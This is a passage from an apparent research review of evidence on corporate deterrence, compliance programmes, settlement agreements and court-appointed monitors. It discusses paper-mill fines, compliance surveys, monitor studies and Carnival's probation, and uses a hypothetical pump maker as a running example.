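The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose that every mill in a state violates its permit in 3% of months. The regulator fines one mill, and every mill's rate falls to 1%. A researcher who compares the fined mill with its neighbours would then find no difference, while one who compares the whole state before and after the fine would find that violations fell by two-thirds. Shimshack and Ward found almost exactly this pattern, and they point out that earlier studies of environmental enforcement had looked only at the sanctioned plant. An average of such studies would greatly understate the effect of fines.

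Regulators' choice of targets can lower the averages further, because most of the company results in the 2014 review compare firms at one point in time, and firms with many penalties often have many violations. But better methods might not raise the average. In that review, studies of punitive sanctions without statistical controls found stronger deterrence than those with them, and older studies generally found stronger deterrence than newer ones. This is some reason not to rely on a single striking result from 2005. Journals' preference for striking results is a less likely explanation, because unpublished studies in the review mostly showed stronger deterrence than published ones.

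The reviews also average across different sanctions and offences. "Punitive sanctions" includes arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution, for offences from price-fixing to pollution. When Simpson and colleagues separated the company results by offence, punitive sanctions significantly reduced environmental and financial crimes, but not the other types. The groups are small, and the method used to analyse them tends to overstate certainty. Still, the review and the paper-mill study found effects in the same direction for environmental offences.

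Paper mills are probably a favourable case. Each mill measures itself against a numerical limit every month and can often comply by running its equipment more carefully. Safety decisions about products seldom have these features, and researchers have hardly studied them in this way. Only one effect size in the 2014 review, 0.6% of the total, concerned consumer safety violations. When the manager at the pump maker graded the alarm fault "minor", nobody broke a numerical limit, so monthly reports would have contained no violation for a later fine to reduce. The mills' reports also do not show who heard about a neighbour's fine, or who then decided to spend more on maintenance.

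## Interviews, surveys and company records on change inside firms

Researchers have questioned managers, counted the parts of compliance systems that companies put in place, and watched staff at work to find out what happens inside companies between a sanction and any change in conduct.

### Who hears about a fine, and who acts on it

The usual account of general deterrence is that a manager learns of another company's punishment, decides the risk is higher than she thought, and spends more on compliance. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, checked each of these steps. They chose eight serious cases that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a Kentucky chemical plant released about 24,000 gallons of sulphuric acid solution into the air, a thousand residents had to leave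 their homes, and the company paid an $850,000 penalty. They then telephoned other facilities in the same industry and area as each case and asked for the person responsible for environmental compliance. About 80% agreed to talk, giving 233 interviews.

Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it, but 89% could remember at least one fine on another company, and 31% remembered a prison sentence. Of those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. This may be partly because few of these cases become news. Thornton and colleagues searched for coverage of 40 EPA announcements and found that only ten had received wide attention, mostly those with a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months.

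Managers who knew of more penalty cases generally did not think detection or punishment was more likely. The one exception was that managers who could describe particular cases in detail thought a company fine was more likely.

Even so, 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their facility to act. The most common response, at 57%, was to review existing programmes. About a third had changed how they monitored their operations, and a similar share had bought new equipment. Facilities whose managers expected detection and a fine, or expected larger fines, were no more likely to have acted than the rest. But the odds that a facility had acted rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each specific case its manager could describe, up to two.

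### Fines as reminders

Fear of punishment may not explain why these companies responded to news of a penalty elsewhere. Thornton and colleagues think that most of them already intended to comply, and that the news reminded them to check whether they still did. Many environmental violations happen because an employee misunderstands a rule or a busy department neglects a procedure. A manager who reads about a spill at another plant may check her own valves even if she thinks a fine is no more likely than before.

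Penalties also seem to reassure companies that spend money on compliance. When interviewers told respondents the actual penalty in their industry's case, 85% called it reasonable, and many described the offenders with contempt. Thornton and colleagues cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the 5% were caught.

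This explanation fits what Shimshack and Ward found at the paper mills, where mills already well within their limits cut pollution after a neighbour's fine, and the size of the fine mattered little. It is still an inference. Thornton and colleagues asked managers how they saw the risk now, but asked about actions taken at any time in the past, so a manager might have acted out of fear years earlier and since relaxed. They also asked how likely a hypothetical violator was to be caught, and a manager who thinks her own company obeys the law could give a high figure without feeling threatened. A manager may also follow the news and review her programmes because she is diligent, in which case the news did not cause the review.

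Managers may also have exaggerated what they did. Thornton and colleagues doubt it, because the most common answer was modest: the company had reviewed its programmes. But a review is also the easiest thing to claim, since it leaves no new equipment to inspect. Reported equipment purchases are better evidence of change, though nobody checked those either.

Companies might still behave differently without fines. For the same project, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants. In *Motivating Management*, they concluded that years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single penalty against the company or another firm. Similarly, a driver in an unfamiliar city obeys the speed limit without having heard of anyone's ticket, but might not if the police had never issued one. Thornton and colleagues add that individual cases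 may matter more when a regulatory programme is new.

The interviews covered only 35 plants in two states, and participation rates ranged from 36% to 56% across groups. Inspection records for electroplaters in Washington state showed that those that took part had spent slightly more time in violation than those that declined, so the worse companies in that group don't appear to have been more likely to refuse.

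A reminder helps a company whose routine is sound but whose staff have stopped following it. The pump maker's problem is instead that its launch manager controls the fault grades. If the head of quality read about a rival's fine and checked the fault log, she would find that every fault had a grade, no major fault was open and the release meeting had followed its procedure. She would probably be reassured, because the manager's control over the grades does not look like a lapse.

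### What companies build after an investigation

Authorities that want to do more than remind firms to comply often ask them to set up a compliance system. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces rules on price-fixing, misleading advertising and product safety, almost always demands one when it settles a case. It also encourages companies it has never investigated to adopt one, because it can pursue very few companies. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and took 20 matters to court.

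Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of Australia's 2,500 largest businesses to see what they had built. They asked factual yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for flattering answers than a question about how committed the company is. Some of the results were:

| What the company had | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| A defined system for handling customer complaints | 91% |
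| A written policy to protect internal whistleblowers | 43% |
| Live training in the law | 34% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Systematic audits by outside professionals | 17% |
| Compliance targets in employees' performance indicators | 13% |
| An employee disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Nearly half of the companies had a quarter or less of the elements on the full list, and only 6% had more than three-quarters. The rarest elements were those that affect a manager's pay or job. None of the elements that Parker and Nielsen report concerns who could stop a sale. The figure for discipline is hard to interpret, because a company with no breaches would also have disciplined nobody, but a lack of breaches would not explain an absence of performance targets.

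Companies that the commission had investigated in the previous six years had more training, reporting by managers, measurement and discipline than other companies. They did not have more compliance staff or better complaints systems, though most companies had a complaints system anyway. An investigation therefore seems to prompt a company to add procedures without adding people to run them. Parker and Nielsen compared companies at a single point in time, so they cannot show what each company had before the investigation, but the lawyers they interviewed described the same sequence. One said that companies revamp their programmes after trouble with the commission as a way of "minimising the penalty". Another said that clients wanted someone to give a talk and rarely asked for an audit.

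### Two explanations of cosmetic compliance

The lawyers' accounts resemble an argument that the law professor Kimberly Krawiec made in a 2003 article on cosmetic compliance and what she called negotiated governance. Courts and prosecutors cannot easily tell a genuine compliance programme from a cheaper imitation, so companies have a reason to buy the imitation, and the lawyers and consultants who sell programmes have little reason to object. Krawiec concluded that the policy could leave society with too little deterrence and high spending on programmes that do not work.

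The sociologist Lauren Edelman had reached a related conclusion in her work on American laws against employment discrimination. Those laws did not spell out what employers had to do, so companies and their advisers worked out their own idea of compliance, with special offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Courts later came to treat these structures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. In her account, nobody has to be cynical, since a personnel director may sincerely believe that the law requires the grievance procedure. Officers hired for show may also begin to press for real change.

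The Australian survey supports Krawiec on what companies buy when they are in trouble. It fits her argument less well for the majority, which had done little even to appear compliant. Many of their systems are better described as neglected than as deceptive. We would expect this from her own reasoning where companies have very little chance of meeting the regulator, since an imitation compliance system is worth paying for only if someone will look at it.

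Parker and Nielsen also asked what managers did in practice to make sure that the company obeyed the law. Companies with more of the formal elements scored higher on this measure, as did companies with more compliance staff. Managers' stated values were not consistently associated with a fuller system. The link between formal elements and practice suggests that at least some of the formal systems had an effect. But in a survey of this kind the same person usually reports on both the system and the practice, and someone who takes pride in the company's manual may also rate its managers generously. It may also be that good managers built the systems, rather than that the systems improved what managers did.

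### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Records of companies' later conduct avoid some of these difficulties. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had committed to regulate themselves later improved their practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those that had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to follow through, while those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to.

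A company that signs a settlement agreement starts with two of these disadvantages. It has usually broken the law, and it promises reform because prosecutors are threatening to charge it. The authority can supply only the remaining condition, close observation. This is a reason to pair any order to adopt a compliance programme with inspections or a monitor.

The findings do not show that threats make reform less likely. Facilities chose whether to commit, and those that committed without pressure may have been more willing to reform from the start. A reluctant company might make a few changes only because it was threatened, and comparing it with willing companies would not reveal this. Surveillance also differs from threats, because an inspector who visits every plant in an industry gives managers a reason to keep their promises without telling any one of them to sign or face charges.

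Earlier work by the same two researchers examined an EPA self-policing programme. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes their finding that participating facilities had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the participants. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among those with worse histories. Regulators seem to have relaxed where it was safe. Promising lighter inspection to every company that signed up would remove pressure from the companies that most needed it.

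### Voluntary and ordered recalls

Carmakers offer a closer comparison with safety decisions, because they recall cars both voluntarily and on a regulator's orders. They might learn more from voluntary recalls, because engineers may look harder for the cause of a problem that the company has chosen to face, while an order may make them defensive. But they might instead learn more from ordered recalls, because an order may push a complacent company into an investigation it would never have begun by itself.

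Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. They used the method economists use to measure how a factory's costs fall with experience, and applied it to how much each additional voluntary or ordered recall lowered a company's later recall rate. Voluntary recalls reduced later ordered recalls more than ordered recalls did. They attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after an order. The effect differed between carmakers with a broad range and specialists, so it is not a rule for every company.

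For the pump maker, shallow learning might mean obeying a regulator's recall order by replacing the alarm in each pump, without asking how a silent alarm got past the release meeting. A manager who had argued for a voluntary recall would be more likely to ask, since she had already admitted that something was wrong.

Ordered recalls are an uncertain measure of learning, however, because they can fall while the number of defects stays the same. Suppose a carmaker has ten serious defects a year. In the first year it recalls six models voluntarily, and the regulator orders the other four recalls. In the second year it acts faster and recalls eight voluntarily. Ordered recalls have halved, although the cars are no safer when they leave the factory. The company has learned to respond to defects sooner, which benefits drivers, but it hasn't learned to prevent them.

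A voluntary recall also usually involves some outside pressure, since the company may act because it expects an order. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage influenced manufacturers' voluntary recalls for severe defects, but not recalls that regulators ordered. Haunschild and Rhee's result therefore suggests, as Short and Toffel's does, that a company may learn more when it acts under general scrutiny than when it carries out a specific instruction, not that carmakers should be left alone.

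### The people who close the gap

Surveys and recall records do not show people changing their routines, so a researcher who wants to see this has to be on site. For *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) spent six years studying how a university created and implemented an environment, health and safety management system for its research laboratories. Such a system sets standards, assigns responsibilities and checks performance, much like the programmes that courts and prosecutors order.

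*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) gives three reasons why laboratories are difficult to regulate: professors have high professional standing, outsiders cannot easily follow their work, and a university's policies are only loosely connected to what its departments do. Professors were also used to ignoring administrative demands. A team of well-known researchers inside a technology company could be hard to supervise for the same reasons.

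The new system did not close the gap between the written rules and laboratory practice, because no set of rules could foresee everything that happens at a bench. Front-line managers dealt with it instead. They kept the laboratories' work within an acceptable distance of the rules, which Huising and Silbey call "relational regulation", and they did so through four practices. An invented example, in which a laboratory keeps leaving chemical waste in unlabelled bottles, gives an idea of each:

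- *Narrating the gap.* The safety coordinator describes openly how the laboratory departs from the rule and how that came about, instead of recording another violation.
- *Inquiring without constraint.* She follows the problem wherever it leads, even into purchasing or building maintenance, which are not her job.
- *Integrating pluralistic accounts.* She puts together what the students, the professor and the waste collectors each know. The students turn out to fill the bottles late at night, when the office that holds the labels is closed.
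- *Crafting pragmatic accommodations.* She puts a roll of labels beside the sink and asks the waste collectors to tell her if bottles arrive without them.

Huising and Silbey conclude that compliance came from managers' understanding of how people depended on one another's work, not from the management system itself. The journal that published the study gave it a prize and praised its account of the coordinators' "halting, uncertain problem-solving work" in a citation reprinted in MIT News' *Anthropologist Silbey receives award for research on forging safety in science labs*. A court can order a company to create the coordinator's post and give her access to every department, but it is much harder to order the curiosity that made her ask about the labels.

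Huising and Silbey found gaps between written procedures and what staff did in an organisation that was making a serious effort, and some of the best safety work consisted of managing those gaps. A monitor who finds such a gap may therefore be wrong to conclude that the procedure is for show. It is more useful to ask whether anyone in the company knows about the gap and is working on it.

But the launch manager at the pump maker could also describe his grading as a pragmatic accommodation that kept work moving. Unlike the safety coordinator, he gained from the accommodation, and it kept the people who approved the release from learning about the fault. The kind of discretion that Huising and Silbey admire is safer when the person using it has no stake in the deadline and has to report how far practice has moved from the rule.

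Six years of observation are better evidence than a telephone interview, because staff cannot easily pretend for that long. But the study covers only one university and does not compare it with a similar institution that lacked the system or the coordinators. Laboratory staff also bear many of the risks of a badly run laboratory, which gives them a reason to help the coordinator. The pump maker's staff have less reason to help, because patients bear the risk of a silent alarm.

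## Statistical studies of corporate monitors and settlement agreements

Unlike the university's safety coordinators, who stayed in their jobs, a monitor leaves after two or three years. In *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) studied companies' records of violations while a monitor was present and after the monitor left. They knew of no earlier statistical test of monitors' effects.

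Gallo and colleagues collected 193 settlement agreements that the Justice Department reached with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, who stayed for 31 months on average. To count violations, the researchers used Violation Tracker, a database from the nonprofit Good Jobs First that lists cases that ended in a penalty from any of 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations from 2000 to 2019, an average of 46 each, but half of the companies had 20 or fewer. The researchers left out Alpha Natural Resources, the coal company that bought Massey Energy, because it alone had 3,840.

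Most of these violations had little to do with the offences that led to the monitors' appointment. Prosecutors appointed 27 of the 59 monitors over foreign bribery and another 15 over fraud or kickbacks. Only two of the 193 agreements concerned environmental offences, and neither required a monitor. But employment cases made up 37% of the recorded violations and environmental cases 25%, while foreign bribery made up 2%. The study therefore mainly tests whether a monitor appointed over bribery or fraud makes a company more law-abiding in general. Leaving out violations of the same type as the original offence barely changed the results.

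### Violations during and after a monitorship

Prosecutors are more likely to require monitors at some kinds of companies than at others. Gallo and colleagues found that companies that had disclosed their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Companies that paid the most were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get one than those that paid the least. Companies with fewer independent directors were also more likely to get a monitor, but size, debt and profit made no detectable difference.

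To allow for different starting levels, the researchers compared changes in violations between the two groups. Suppose monitored companies average four violations a year before their agreements and three while the monitor is there, and unmonitored companies average five in both periods. Violations at the monitored companies would have fallen by 25% relative to the others. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. Their trends before the agreements looked similar, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

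A second problem is that an agreement with a monitor usually requires other reforms too. Prosecutors required a compliance programme in 97% of the agreements with monitors and 75% of those without, and changes to the board in 78% and 40% respectively. Gallo and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They matched companies on features such as size, total payment and ordered board changes. They weighted the unmonitored companies so that the two groups had similar characteristics overall. They also paired companies whose agreements described the compliance requirements in similar words, ignoring passages about the monitor.

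The table converts their estimates to percentages. Each figure is the change in violations at monitored companies relative to the comparison group, measured from the period before the original offence.

| Comparison group | After the offence, before the agreement | Monitor on site | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unmonitored companies | −6% | −23% | −9% |
| Matched on company and agreement | −17% | −25% | −13% |
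| Reweighted to be similar | +1% | −27% | −2% |
| Paired by wording of the agreement | −2% | −19% | −1% |

Violations were lower in every comparison while the monitor was on site. Gallo and colleagues' main estimates range from 18% to 25%, depending on which other reforms they account for. The difference in the last row just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The second row is less convincing than it looks because, unlike in the other rows, most of the difference existed before the monitor arrived. Measured from the period just before the agreement, violations fell by only about 9%.

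Unmeasured differences between firms could still explain the result. For example, prosecutors may have appointed monitors at firms where new managers were already fixing problems. Gallo and colleagues calculate that such differences would have to be at least twice as strong as the measured ones to account for the whole effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers can measure only the differences they find in agreements, accounts and databases.

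The benefit is modest when measured in number of violations. Gallo and colleagues associate a monitor with 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they get this by applying the 18–25% reduction to an average of 46 violations over 20 years. At that rate, a company would have about six violations during a 31-month monitorship, so the same percentage reduction would mean one or two fewer.

The researchers conclude that violations return to earlier levels once the monitor leaves. The central estimates suggest this, especially in the last two rows, but they are imprecise. In the first row, the 95% confidence interval for the period after the monitor left runs from 26% fewer violations to 12% more. The data are therefore compatible with the benefit disappearing entirely or lasting in full. The study found no lasting benefit, but it did not show that there is none.

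If the benefit did disappear, that would be evidence that the benefit came from the monitor. Companies without monitors also faced prosecution if they breached their agreements, so that threat alone cannot explain why monitored companies did better only for a time.

Some other reforms were associated with fewer violations even after the agreement ended. Companies that had to change their boards had 19% fewer violations during the agreement than those that did not, and 15% fewer afterwards, although the second figure narrowly misses statistical significance. This fits Arlen and Kahan's argument that an order should change who controls the firm's policing, since a new director can stay after the monitor has left. Companies that had to change their accounting had 26% fewer violations both during and after the agreement. But they already had 19% fewer before it, so the order probably caused only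 a small part of the difference. Monitors did not appear to make either reform last longer.

### Whether regulators went easier on monitored companies

Recorded violations would also fall if inspectors skipped companies that already had a monitor, or if agencies held back penalties until the monitor had finished. Gallo and colleagues checked the first possibility for companies that the EPA inspects and found no evidence that the agency inspected monitored companies less than others during the monitorship.

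This evidence is useful because environmental cases made up a quarter of all the violations. But the EPA is only one of 47 agencies, and it could inspect as often as before while imposing fewer penalties. A monitor could also persuade a company to settle complaints privately before they reached the database. Better reporting under a monitor, on the other hand, could hide part of a real improvement.

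The timing of recorded violations is also hard to interpret, because cases often take months or years to reach a penalty. If the database dates violations by penalty, some violations recorded during a monitorship happened before the monitor arrived, and some recorded afterwards happened while the monitor was still there. A bribery monitor who improved conduct from the first day might then seem to have no effect for a year or more, and the benefit would seem to continue after the monitor left. Changes in conduct alone therefore make it hard to explain the immediate fall and later rise that Gallo and colleagues found, unless penalties followed quickly.

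Like the paper mills' reports, the database would omit a decision such as the pump maker's unless an agency discovered the silent alarm and penalised the company.

### What executives said about ethics

To find out how monitors might reduce violations, Gallo and colleagues looked for changes in a company's norms, meaning the behaviour that colleagues expect of each other. They analysed only the questions and answers from conference calls in which executives discuss earnings with investors, because prepared speeches are easier to polish. They used a machine-learning program to find words that appear in similar contexts to "ethics" and "compliance", then measured how often those words came up, giving more weight to distinctive ones.

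While a monitor was on site, the measure rose by 24–28% of its average value relative to unmonitored companies. Gallo and colleagues report that the increase did not last, but their estimates do not show a decline. The increase was 0.26 or 0.31 during the monitorship, depending on which calls they included, and 0.27 or 0.34 afterwards, though the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

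The measure is also only an indirect indicator of conduct. Executives may talk about compliance because an analyst has asked about the monitor, and a company practising cosmetic compliance would probably talk about it a lot. At the pump maker, the chief executive could discuss ethics at length without knowing who grades the faults. When the researchers tested whether norms explained the fall in violations, the estimated effect through norms was small and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

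They also identified 57 of the 59 monitors. About 72% were former prosecutors, similar to Ford and Hess's earlier count, and they had an average of 27 years' legal experience. About a quarter had been monitors before. Companies whose monitors had done the job before or stayed longer showed more lasting changes in norms. This may be because experienced monitors know where to look and new habits need time to settle. But only about 14 of the monitors had done the job before, and the result is based on what executives said rather than what their companies did. Prosecutors may also have assigned experienced monitors to companies that were more likely to reform.

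### What a monitor costs

Gallo and colleagues estimate the direct cost of a monitor at about 2% of a company's net income, or $20 million for a company that earns $1 billion. They pieced this estimate together from various sources. The cost can reach tens of millions of dollars, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works. The researchers found no sign that companies restructured to cover it.

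A less visible drawback of monitors may be reduced innovation. Monitored companies filed fewer patents relative to unmonitored ones, and the stock market valued their new patents less. Unlike the fall in violations, these declines persisted after the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues had expected that monitors might make firms more risk-averse, and they suggest that the loss of innovation may explain why managers give up on compliance once the monitor has gone.

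The offences themselves are another possible cause. Companies with monitors had more serious offences, which may drive away researchers or use up money for years even without a monitor. Patents are also a poor measure for banks and other financial firms, which made up a quarter of the sample.

A loss of output does not always harm society. If the pump maker's engineers spend six weeks tracing an alarm fault, they have six weeks less for new designs, but a safety reform is meant to shift their time in this way. It would be more worrying if they spent those weeks preparing documents for the monitor. A count of patents cannot distinguish these two uses of time, and Gallo and colleagues do not claim to have weighed all the drawbacks against the benefits.

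### Settlement agreements compared with guilty pleas

Every company in that study had a settlement agreement, so the study cannot show whether a conviction would have worked better. The usual objection to convicting a company is that it can destroy the firm, as it did the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (Shirley, 2023) cites a study by Markoff that found no company that went out of business because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. A guilty plea may give a company a stronger reason to reform, since the company can lose contracts and licences. But unlike a settlement agreement, a plea usually leaves the reforms to the company.

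Shirley compared listed companies that settled with those that pleaded guilty between 2003 and 2018, using several measures of later misconduct. The results point in different directions:

| Later event | Result |
|---|---|
| Another criminal prosecution | Less likely after a settlement agreement |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | Less likely after a settlement agreement |
| Violation of federal, state or local regulations | More likely after a settlement agreement than after a guilty plea |
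| Weak internal financial controls, after financial crimes | More likely after a guilty plea than after a settlement agreement |
| Correction of past accounts, after financial crimes | More likely after both |

Shirley thinks the reforms that prosecutors required may explain the lower risk of another prosecution, because she found no similar fall after guilty pleas. She may be right, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the next prosecution, and Jennings found that prosecutors seldom return to companies with which they have settled. Many agencies record regulatory violations, and most of them took no part in the settlement. A company could therefore have fewer prosecutions and more recorded violations even if it breaks the law as often as before. Closer scrutiny after a settlement could also increase the number of violations recorded.

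Selection also affects the comparison, because prosecutors offer settlement agreements mostly to large companies, which have more subsidiaries, more employees and more chances to break a rule. In Shirley's unadjusted data, most repeat offenders had settled their cases with such agreements. After she adjusted for differences between companies, settling firms were less likely to be prosecuted again. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of adjustments, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones.

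Shirley says her finding on regulatory violations confirms the rise that Gallo and colleagues saw when monitors left. The two results are compatible, but Gallo and colleagues compared settlement agreements with and without a monitor, whereas Shirley compared settlement agreements with guilty pleas. Only about a third of settlement agreements bring in a monitor, so monitors could reduce violations even if settling companies as a group have more violations than convicted ones.

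*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, a preliminary paper by De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), examines whether settlements protect employees and shareholders, as prosecutors intend. It compares 109 companies that settled with 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, shareholders' returns, adjusted for normal returns, were 21.4 percentage points lower at the companies that settled. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower and employment growth 11 points lower.

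These figures are surprising if settlements are meant to be the gentler option. Reforms can be expensive, however. Walmart agreed to pay $137 million in its 2019 foreign-bribery case but, according to Shirley, said its investigations and compliance improvements cost more than $900 million. But prosecutors are supposed to offer settlements where a conviction would do the most collateral damage, so they may have chosen companies that were already fragile. A company may also lose sales because it has stopped paying bribes to win them, which would be a sign that the settlement had worked.

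Investors and auditors seem to view monitors more favorably than these results might suggest. Shirley cites a 2022 study by Files and colleagues, which found lower audit fees and more credible financial reporting at companies with monitors. A client with bad accounts gives auditors more work and exposes them to lawsuits, so a lower fee may reflect a real fall in risk. It may also mean that the monitor has done some of the auditor's checking. Either way, the finding is about accounting, and an auditor would have no reason to charge the pump maker less because its engineers could now report alarm faults freely.

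### Changes in American policy on monitors

Prosecutors' enthusiasm for monitors has risen and fallen with changes of government. The 2008 Morford memorandum described how to select a monitor and what the monitor's duties should be, but gave less guidance on when to appoint one. Companies soon complained to the Government Accountability Office about the cost and scope of monitorships. Monitors still became more common under President Obama. Compliance Week reports that Charles Duross oversaw 17 monitorships between 2010 and 2014 as head of the Justice Department's foreign-bribery unit.

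In 2018, under President Trump, the assistant attorney general Brian Benczkowski wrote that many cases would not need a monitor, and that prosecutors should limit a monitor's scope to the problem that made one necessary. But in 2021 the deputy attorney general Lisa Monaco called monitors "an effective means of reducing the risk of repeat misconduct" and told prosecutors to consider them case by case. The following year she advised appointing one where a company's culture needed significant reform.

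The Justice Department's procedures for selecting monitors changed less than its willingness to use them. Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, described the Criminal Division's new rules as much the same in substance and purpose as Benczkowski's. A U.S. Department of Justice (2023) policy of the same date extended a public selection process to every U.S. Attorney's office. The Antitrust Division set out its own procedure in Assefi's *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* in January 2025.

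In May 2025, the Criminal Division under the second Trump administration issued the Galeotti memorandum. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists limits on cost and compulsory meetings between company, monitor and prosecutors among the memorandum's most notable changes. The department-wide policy of March 2026 continued the move away from monitors. Corporate enforcement overall changed less abruptly, at least at first. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 resolutions in 2025, not dramatically different from earlier years, though companies paid less in total.

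These swings are awkward for companies but useful to researchers. Suppose two similar companies settle similar bribery cases, one in 2014 and the other in 2019. If only the first gets a monitor, the reason may be who was in office rather than how badly the company was run. Gallo and colleagues use this argument to defend their comparison. Their data give it some support, because adding the year of the agreement to their model raised the share of variation in monitor appointments it explained from 18% to 26%. Some of the remaining 74% may reflect things that prosecutors knew about the companies and researchers do not.

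A stricter test would compare all the companies that settled under a government that favoured monitors with all those that settled under one that did not, whether or not each company got a monitor. Prosecutors' choices about which companies to monitor would then not bias the comparison. But the test would need many more cases than the 193 agreements reached over 19 years. If 40% of companies got monitors in one period and 10% in the other, and each monitor reduced violations by 20%, average violations in the two groups would differ by only about 6%, which would be hard to tell from chance with so few agreements.

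Governments that dislike monitors may also enforce environmental and employment law less strictly, which would lower recorded violations at all companies. Researchers could allow for this by tracking similar companies that were never prosecuted. If prosecutors end some monitorships early because of the 2025 memorandum, and not because the companies have reformed, researchers could also compare those companies with ones whose monitorships ran to term. That would be a better test of whether longer monitorships make reforms last.

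## Four supervised companies: Carnival, PG&E, Wells Fargo and Boeing

For a few companies, court filings and regulators' orders show what a supervisor asked for, what the company refused and what happened next, details that an average across 59 monitored companies leaves out. Carnival spent five years on probation with a monitor. The judge overseeing PG&E's probation used it to press the company about a new danger. Wells Fargo could not grow until its regulator accepted the changes it had made. Boeing reported on its own progress under a settlement agreement.

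### Carnival: probation with a court-appointed monitor

In 2013 an engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* noticed the crew bypassing the equipment that checks oily waste water before it goes into the sea. His supervisors condoned it, so he took photographs, resigned and went to the British maritime authorities. Investigators found similar violations going back to at least 2005, and similar practices on four other ships. The ship belonged to Princess Cruise Lines, a subsidiary of Carnival, which already had convictions from the 1990s and 2002. Seitz (2022), the judge in the case, wrote in a letter to the Sentencing Commission that the new offences began while the company was supposed to be carrying out a compliance plan from the earlier case. One employee recalled that the company "took their foot off the gas" after that plan ended early, in 2006.

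Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and in April 2017 the judge ordered it to pay $40 million: $27 million for conspiracy, $500,000 for each of the six other counts, and $10 million for conservation projects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*, this was the largest criminal fine ever for deliberate pollution from ships. Florida Bulldog (2022) gives Carnival's 2019 revenue as $20.8 billion, or about $40 million every 17 hours.

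The judge also imposed five years of probation, the legal maximum, with a 57-page environmental plan that covered Carnival's other cruise lines when they sailed to American ports. An outside auditor inspected ships and offices against the plan, while a monitor looked for the causes of failures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Final Status Report* (2022) lists 151 ship audits, 31 audits on shore and 1,011 findings. The monitor's team also obtained more than 250,000 pages of documents. The Miami Herald reports that the monitor flagged more than 800 incidents in the first year, including illegal discharges of oil, sewage and food waste. The original crime did not recur that year, and the number of incidents was high partly because the outsiders looked so hard.

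Carnival proposed three candidates for monitor, and its favourite got the post. The company then tried to limit his work through the wording of his contract, his budget and the number of ships he could visit. It asked to see audits in advance and argued that security rules made unannounced audits impossible. From June 2017 it also sent undisclosed teams to ships shortly before audits to find and fix problems. After the judge objected in December, a second undisclosed programme began within days and ran until March 2018. Carnival's compliance manager, who was responsible for carrying out the court's plan, did not know about the second programme.

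An auditor who sees only prepared ships cannot tell how the crew runs them the rest of the time or why the faults keep coming back, even though fixing a fault before an inspection is better than leaving it. Carnival also proposed that a serious problem should not count as a "major non-conformity" if the company had found and fixed it first. Arlen's argument about self-policing partly supports this, since a firm needs a reason to look for its own faults. But the court relied on the record of serious problems to find patterns. A lower penalty for faults the company found itself would have kept both the incentive and the record. When prosecutors and the Coast Guard rejected the proposal, a Carnival official who had retired from the Coast Guard asked his former colleagues there for support.

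In March 2019 the probation office asked the judge to revoke Carnival's probation. At a hearing in April, the judge said she was considering barring the company's ships from every American port. In June the chairman and chief executive came to court, and the company admitted six violations and paid another $20 million. It also agreed to appoint a chief compliance officer, add a director with compliance experience and pay for 15 more audits a year. If it missed the deadlines for restructuring, it would owe up to $10 million a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty to Environmental Probation*. A year's delay could have cost $3.65 billion, roughly Carnival's annual profit before the pandemic.

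Seitz thought the fines had limited effect by themselves. The leaders got personally involved only after she threatened to close the ports, which she called a "nuclear option" and not very practical. She also made the chairman and chief executive attend her quarterly hearings, let employees listen by telephone, and published the monitor's reports. She credits these steps with modest gains.

### Carnival's investigations and their missing causes

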